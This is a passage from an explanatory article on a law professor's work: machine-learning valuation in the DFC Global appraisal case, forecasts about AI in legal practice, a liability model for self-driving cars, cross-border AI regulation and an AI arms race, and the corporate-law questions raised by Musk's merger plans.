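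For Landstar, all three versions came within 4.5% of the actual ratio of market value to earnings. Across all 10,000 cases, the predictions were centered near the true value and varied less than the median of the 24 conventional estimates. They improved when the authors estimated market value directly, and again with daily instead of quarterly data.

The method based on daily stock returns gave the best results. It starts with the target's market value at the end of the last quarter, predicts the percentage change each day from the returns of the target's peers and the wider market, and compounds the changes. If a company starts at $100 million and the model predicts a 1% rise followed by a 2% fall, the estimate is $98.98 million.

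Machine learning accounts for only part of this. Ordinary regression on a simple average of the peers, using daily returns, did better than lasso using daily market values, and the authors concluded that the daily returns mattered most. In the simulation, the approach also has an advantage over the conventional method because it starts from the target's own market value no more than 50 trading days earlier, which a private company would not have. The new methods also assume that the target's value will keep moving with its peers' values as it did before, which may not be true of a company approaching bankruptcy.

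### The DFC Global case

The authors tried their methods on a well-known Delaware dispute. The private equity firm Lone Star bought DFC Global, a payday lender, in 2014 for $9.50 a share. Some shareholders thought this was too little and asked the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value. Their expert put it at $17.90 a share, and the company's expert at $7.94.

The judge, Chancellor Andre Bouchard, averaged the $13.07 estimate from a forecast of the company's future cash flows, the $8.07 estimate from comparable companies, and the $9.50 deal price. The result was $10.21. He later raised that figure slightly, the Delaware Supreme Court sent the case back to him, and the parties settled.

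| Method | Estimated value per share |
|---|---|
| Company's expert | $7.94 |
| Shareholders' expert | $17.90 |
| Chancellor Bouchard's first decision | $10.21 |
| Penalized regression, quarterly market value | $13.59 to $15.08 |
| Penalized regression, daily market value | $6.98 to $9.74 |
| Penalized regression, daily returns | $8.04 to $9.19 |

Baker and colleagues prefer daily returns because that approach had the smallest errors in the simulation. They put their preferred value at around $10, close to Bouchard's figure, but this does not fit the range of $8.04 to $9.19 they report for daily returns. That range is entirely below the deal price and closer to the company expert's figure than to Bouchard's.

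DFC is also an awkward test case because it was a lender. The simulation excluded financial companies because they fund themselves and invest differently from other companies, so its 10,000 trials provide little evidence of how accurate the methods are for a company like DFC.

The authors raise the objection that experts could shop among statistical models instead of among comparable companies. In the table, the highest regression estimate for DFC is about 2.2 times the lowest, and the two experts in the real case were about as far apart. Courts would also have to consider more complex models, such as neural networks, which the authors did not test.

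The authors reply that better models leave less room for manipulation because their predictions vary less overall. They also say a judge could require each expert to report the size of a model's errors on data it has not seen, and give more or all of the weight to the model with the smallest errors. For DFC, that would count against the quarterly estimates of $13.59 and above, because the quarterly models did worse in the simulation.

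This improves on asking a judge which expert sounds more reasonable. But the experts could still argue about which companies, dates and measure of error to use in the comparison. The court would do better to settle those questions before either side sees how its model performs.

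## Views on AI in legal work, liability and regulation

Talley's projects raised the question of how much of a lawyer's work a computer could do. The first public answer listed on his CV is the John R. Coen Lecture, which he gave at the University of Colorado in March 2016. He published the argument two years later as *Is the Future of Law a Driverless Car?* Chatbots that can draft a contract did not exist then, so the article is now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what an early user of machine learning in law expected from the technology.

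### Whether computers will replace lawyers

Talley argued that data analysis would keep spreading through law, even into areas where people had always made the decisions, and he used the waiver classifier to show how. But the most powerful methods needed practitioners to train, calibrate and supervise them. Judges and legislators also keep changing the law for complicated reasons, and programs that predict from past examples handle those changes badly. He therefore doubted that the technology would displace much of law, even if it transformed legal practice.

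Talley was right that machine learning would spread in legal work. In Columbia Law School's *Decoding the Data Revolution*, he said that it had "already overtaken much of" due diligence, the checking of a company's contracts and records before a deal. Law firms were also using software to search millions of pages for evidence. Talley and his colleague Joshua Mitts had applied machine learning to thousands of company filings and found that traders were quietly selling stock before companies disclosed cyberattacks. Lawyers have since begun using language models for legal research and drafting, tasks a classifier cannot do.

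The claim that these programs need lawyers to train them has held up least well over time. Talley put it most strongly to Bryla, saying that nobody can really automate a legal process without a good set of hand-labelled data. He said that good data scientists had been scarce when he started but were now plentiful, and that too few people had the legal knowledge to label documents.

The interview is undated. It took place in autumn 2019 at the earliest, because Bryla finished college in 2018 and was in his second year of law school, and in 2025 at the latest, because Talley still held the chair he gave up that year. Neither mentions chatbots, which suggests a date before 2023.

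If so, Talley accurately described the methods of the time. Large language models differ because they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text before anyone gives them a legal task. A lawyer can now describe a corporate opportunity waiver in a paragraph and ask a model which passages contain one, without labelling any examples.

Lawyers still have to label passages to find out how often a language model is wrong. If Rauterberg and Talley repeated their study with one, it could sort all the candidate passages, but they would have to read a random sample themselves before they could trust the count. If the model agreed with them on 93% of 400 passages, its rate of agreement across all the passages would probably be between about 90.5% and 95.5%. So the lawyers' job shifts from training the program to testing it, and Talley's point about calibration and supervision still holds.

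However, even if lawyers are still needed, they may be needed in smaller numbers. In the waiver study, people read fewer than a tenth of the passages. Without the program, they would have had to read them all or, more likely, would never have done the study. Whether cheaper analysis reduces lawyers' work depends on whether it usually replaces reading they would otherwise have done or makes new projects possible, and Talley's argument does not settle that. Mitts was optimistic, telling Columbia Law School that the new tools would open up markets such as wills and landlord-tenant disputes, including in poorer communities that the legal industry had served badly.

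The weaker of Talley's two arguments about changes in the law concerns prediction. In the law school's account, law differs from chess, where the rules never change, because a Supreme Court ruling can abruptly alter the meaning of settled law. A classifier trained on Delaware loyalty cases from before 2025 would have misclassified some later ones, because Senate Bill 21 changed the rules. But a language model can read the new statute before it answers, as a lawyer would. Lawyers also have trouble predicting when a court will overturn a precedent.

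The stronger argument is that accurate predictions cannot settle what the law ought to be or what a client ought to do. Talley told the law school that machine learning would not take over "which decisions you make based on that information." A model may recommend that a board accept a merger, but the directors still owe the fiduciary duties and are accountable for breaching them. They remain in charge of the decision only if they think about the recommendation rather than approve whatever the model suggests.

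Talley advised law students to learn how predictive models work and some of the vocabulary. He compared the models to legal databases. When he started law school in 1991 he had to fetch cases from the shelves, but within a year or two he could search for them on a computer, and he told Bryla that lawyers who did not learn to do this fell behind quickly. He did not think students necessarily had to learn to code, because lawyers could cheaply hire data scientists to write any code they needed. AI tools now write much of that code, so his advice about coding still holds, but for a different reason.

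Talley also lists a 2026 keynote that opened a meeting of the Asian Law and Economics Association in Singapore. According to the talk's title, law and economics needs theory "more than ever" after the empirical and AI revolutions. His own work on self-driving car accidents is almost entirely theoretical.

### Self-driving cars and careless drivers

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Courts in many states divide the cost of such accidents by comparative negligence, which means each party pays according to how far it fell short of proper care. A self-driving car complicates this because the companies that built and programmed it may also be at fault.

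In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2020), Talley and the Columbia engineers Xuan Di and Xu Chen modeled the problem as a game with three levels. A lawmaker first decides how strict the standard of care should be for human drivers compared with self-driving cars. A single manufacturer then chooses how good its sensors will be, which determines how careful all its cars are. Finally, human drivers decide how careful to be when they meet another vehicle, knowing whether it is self-driving or driven by a human.

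Drivers weigh the effort of paying attention against their own share of the expected crash losses, and the manufacturer weighs the price of sensors against its share. The lawmaker considers everyone's precautions and crash losses.

When a human-driven car and a self-driving car collide, the driver's share of the loss is

(*S*<sub>d</sub> / *c*<sub>d</sub>) ÷ (*S*<sub>d</sub> / *c*<sub>d</sub> + *S*<sub>m</sub> / *c*<sub>m</sub>),

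where *S* is the legal standard, *c* is the care actually taken, and the letters d and m stand for the driver and the manufacturer. If the standards are equal and the self-driving car is twice as careful as the driver, the driver pays two-thirds. If the lawmaker doubles the standard for self-driving cars, the driver pays half.

This formula corrects a flaw in *Automatorts*, an earlier paper by Friedman and Talley. Under the earlier formula, if two parties had both exceeded the legal standard and still crashed, the more careful one paid more.

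The central result is that drivers take less care when they meet a self-driving car than when they meet another human driver. Economists call this moral hazard. A careful self-driving car will avoid many crashes whatever the human driver does, so her attention prevents fewer of them but takes as much effort as before.

In the model's baseline equations, a driver who meets another human chooses a care level of about 0.61 (care has no natural unit), and the two have a 7.6% chance of crashing. If she meets a self-driving car with a care level of 1.5, she cuts her own to about 0.32, even though she would now pay 82% of any loss instead of half. The chance of a crash falls to 5.2%, but it would have fallen to 4.5% if she had stayed as careful as before, so her reduced care cancels about a fifth of the gain in safety.

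Di and colleagues then varied the share of self-driving cars on the road. As that share rises to about 70%, the manufacturer keeps improving its cars and human drivers become less careful around them. Beyond 70%, the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors and drivers become slightly more careful again. Crashes between the two kinds of vehicle are most common when each makes up about half of the traffic, largely because they meet most often then. The total crash rate still falls as self-driving cars spread.

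That depends on the manufacturer caring enough about crashes. In the model, when it cared mostly about the price of sensors, its cars drove less carefully than humans, and the roads grew more dangerous until self-driving cars made up about 40% of traffic. Giving self-driving cars their own lanes could also increase crashes. The manufacturer no longer had to worry about hitting human drivers, so it bought worse sensors, and the total crash rate was higher than on shared roads until self-driving cars reached about 60% of traffic.

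The best liability rule in the model is stricter on human drivers while they are the majority and stricter on self-driving cars after that. The authors conclude that a well-designed rule is crucial for preventing moral hazard, but their simulations only weakly support this. The best rule lowered total costs only slightly compared with treating both kinds of vehicle equally, and once self-driving cars were in the majority, it made human drivers less careful than equal treatment did. This makes sense because sensors in the model provide care at lower cost than human attention does, so the lawmaker can reduce costs by putting more of the burden on the manufacturer.

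The crash rates are also too high to serve as forecasts. Di and colleagues wrote that they fitted the human crash rate to a study of 109 drivers, who had 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents. That is about 0.8%, but the paper gives it as 0.08, or 8%, and the baseline equations produce a rate close to 8%. The misplaced decimal point seems to have carried into the model. The error does not change the reason drivers relax, but thresholds such as 70% depend on the numbers Di and colleagues chose, and there is no reason to expect them on real roads.

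### Regulation across borders

Talley told Bryla that AI needs some regulation because its effects may be so large. He considered whether one big market could regulate it for everyone. A company may prefer to follow the strictest major market's rules everywhere rather than make a different product for each country. His Columbia colleague Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect," after the European Union's influence on products sold elsewhere. Many countries also apply their laws to conduct abroad.

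Talley doubted that this would work as well for AI, because a company can adjust software for each country much more cheaply than it can adjust a physical product. The company might then follow strict rules where they exist and sell a riskier version elsewhere. He gave the example of lending algorithms that unintentionally discriminate against Black borrowers, and mentioned dangerous AI software in general. He therefore thought international cooperation might be necessary.

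His argument fits some rules better than others. A company can easily block a feature in one country or change a chatbot's answers there. Rules about training are harder to confine to one market, because training a leading model is very expensive and few companies would want to do it twice. One large market could therefore have considerable influence over how companies train models, even if it had little over how they use them elsewhere.

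### An AI arms race

Bryla also asked Talley, who has taught game theory, whether AI could lead to a new arms race. Talley expected it would. He described the contest as winner-takes-all, so no country has a reason to slow down by itself.

Talley, who grew up in Los Alamos, thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are large and difficult to build, but he described AI as mostly code that anyone with a laptop can write, which makes it hard to know which country is doing what. Its effects are also less certain. The nuclear powers held back partly because of "mutually assured destruction," the knowledge that a war would destroy both sides, but AI has no such deterrent. If the leading countries agreed to stop developing AI, smaller and less scrupulous ones outside the agreement could overtake them.

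The laptop comparison now looks wrong for the most capable systems, because training them takes large data centers full of specialized chips, which inspectors could count more easily than lines of code. But Talley's worry still applies after training, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it and run it on far less equipment. An agreement that limited training would therefore be easier to check than one that limited use.

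Talley guessed that the AI arms race would look like the spying of the 1950s, with its gadgets and decoys, and that countries would overinvest in AI weapons. He also saw some benefit, because military research can be useful elsewhere. His example was the supercomputer, which he said people built to simulate nuclear explosions. Weapons laboratories were important early customers, but so were codebreakers and weather forecasters. Governments could also have paid for faster computers without building the warheads, so the example is weak evidence that an arms race is a good way to fund research.

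### Elon Musk's companies

Columbia Law School's *News From Columbia Law* also lists Talley in connection with a *Los Angeles Times* article on Elon Musk's plans to merge SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX is partly an AI company because of its deal to acquire xAI, which owns the chatbot Grok. Axios covered that deal in February 2026 in *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*.

Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceX and Tesla were exploring a merger. The combined company would be worth more than $3.5 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Elon Musk wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace that SpaceX's governance gives Musk "a tremendous amount of control" and that he would probably like the same at Tesla. She and Talley co-wrote a 2026 working paper on values investing.

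A merger like this raises questions about the duty of loyalty, since Musk has a large interest in both companies and the terms decide whose shareholders do better. In 2020 Talley and two co-authors discussed Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company that Musk chaired, and in 2022 he and Ann Lipton wrote about the lawsuit over Musk's attempt to back out of buying Twitter.

xAI also raises the problem in *Guth v. Loft*. Musk founded it in 2023 while he was running Tesla, which develops AI for its cars and robots, so Tesla's shareholders could ask whether the opportunity had belonged to their company.
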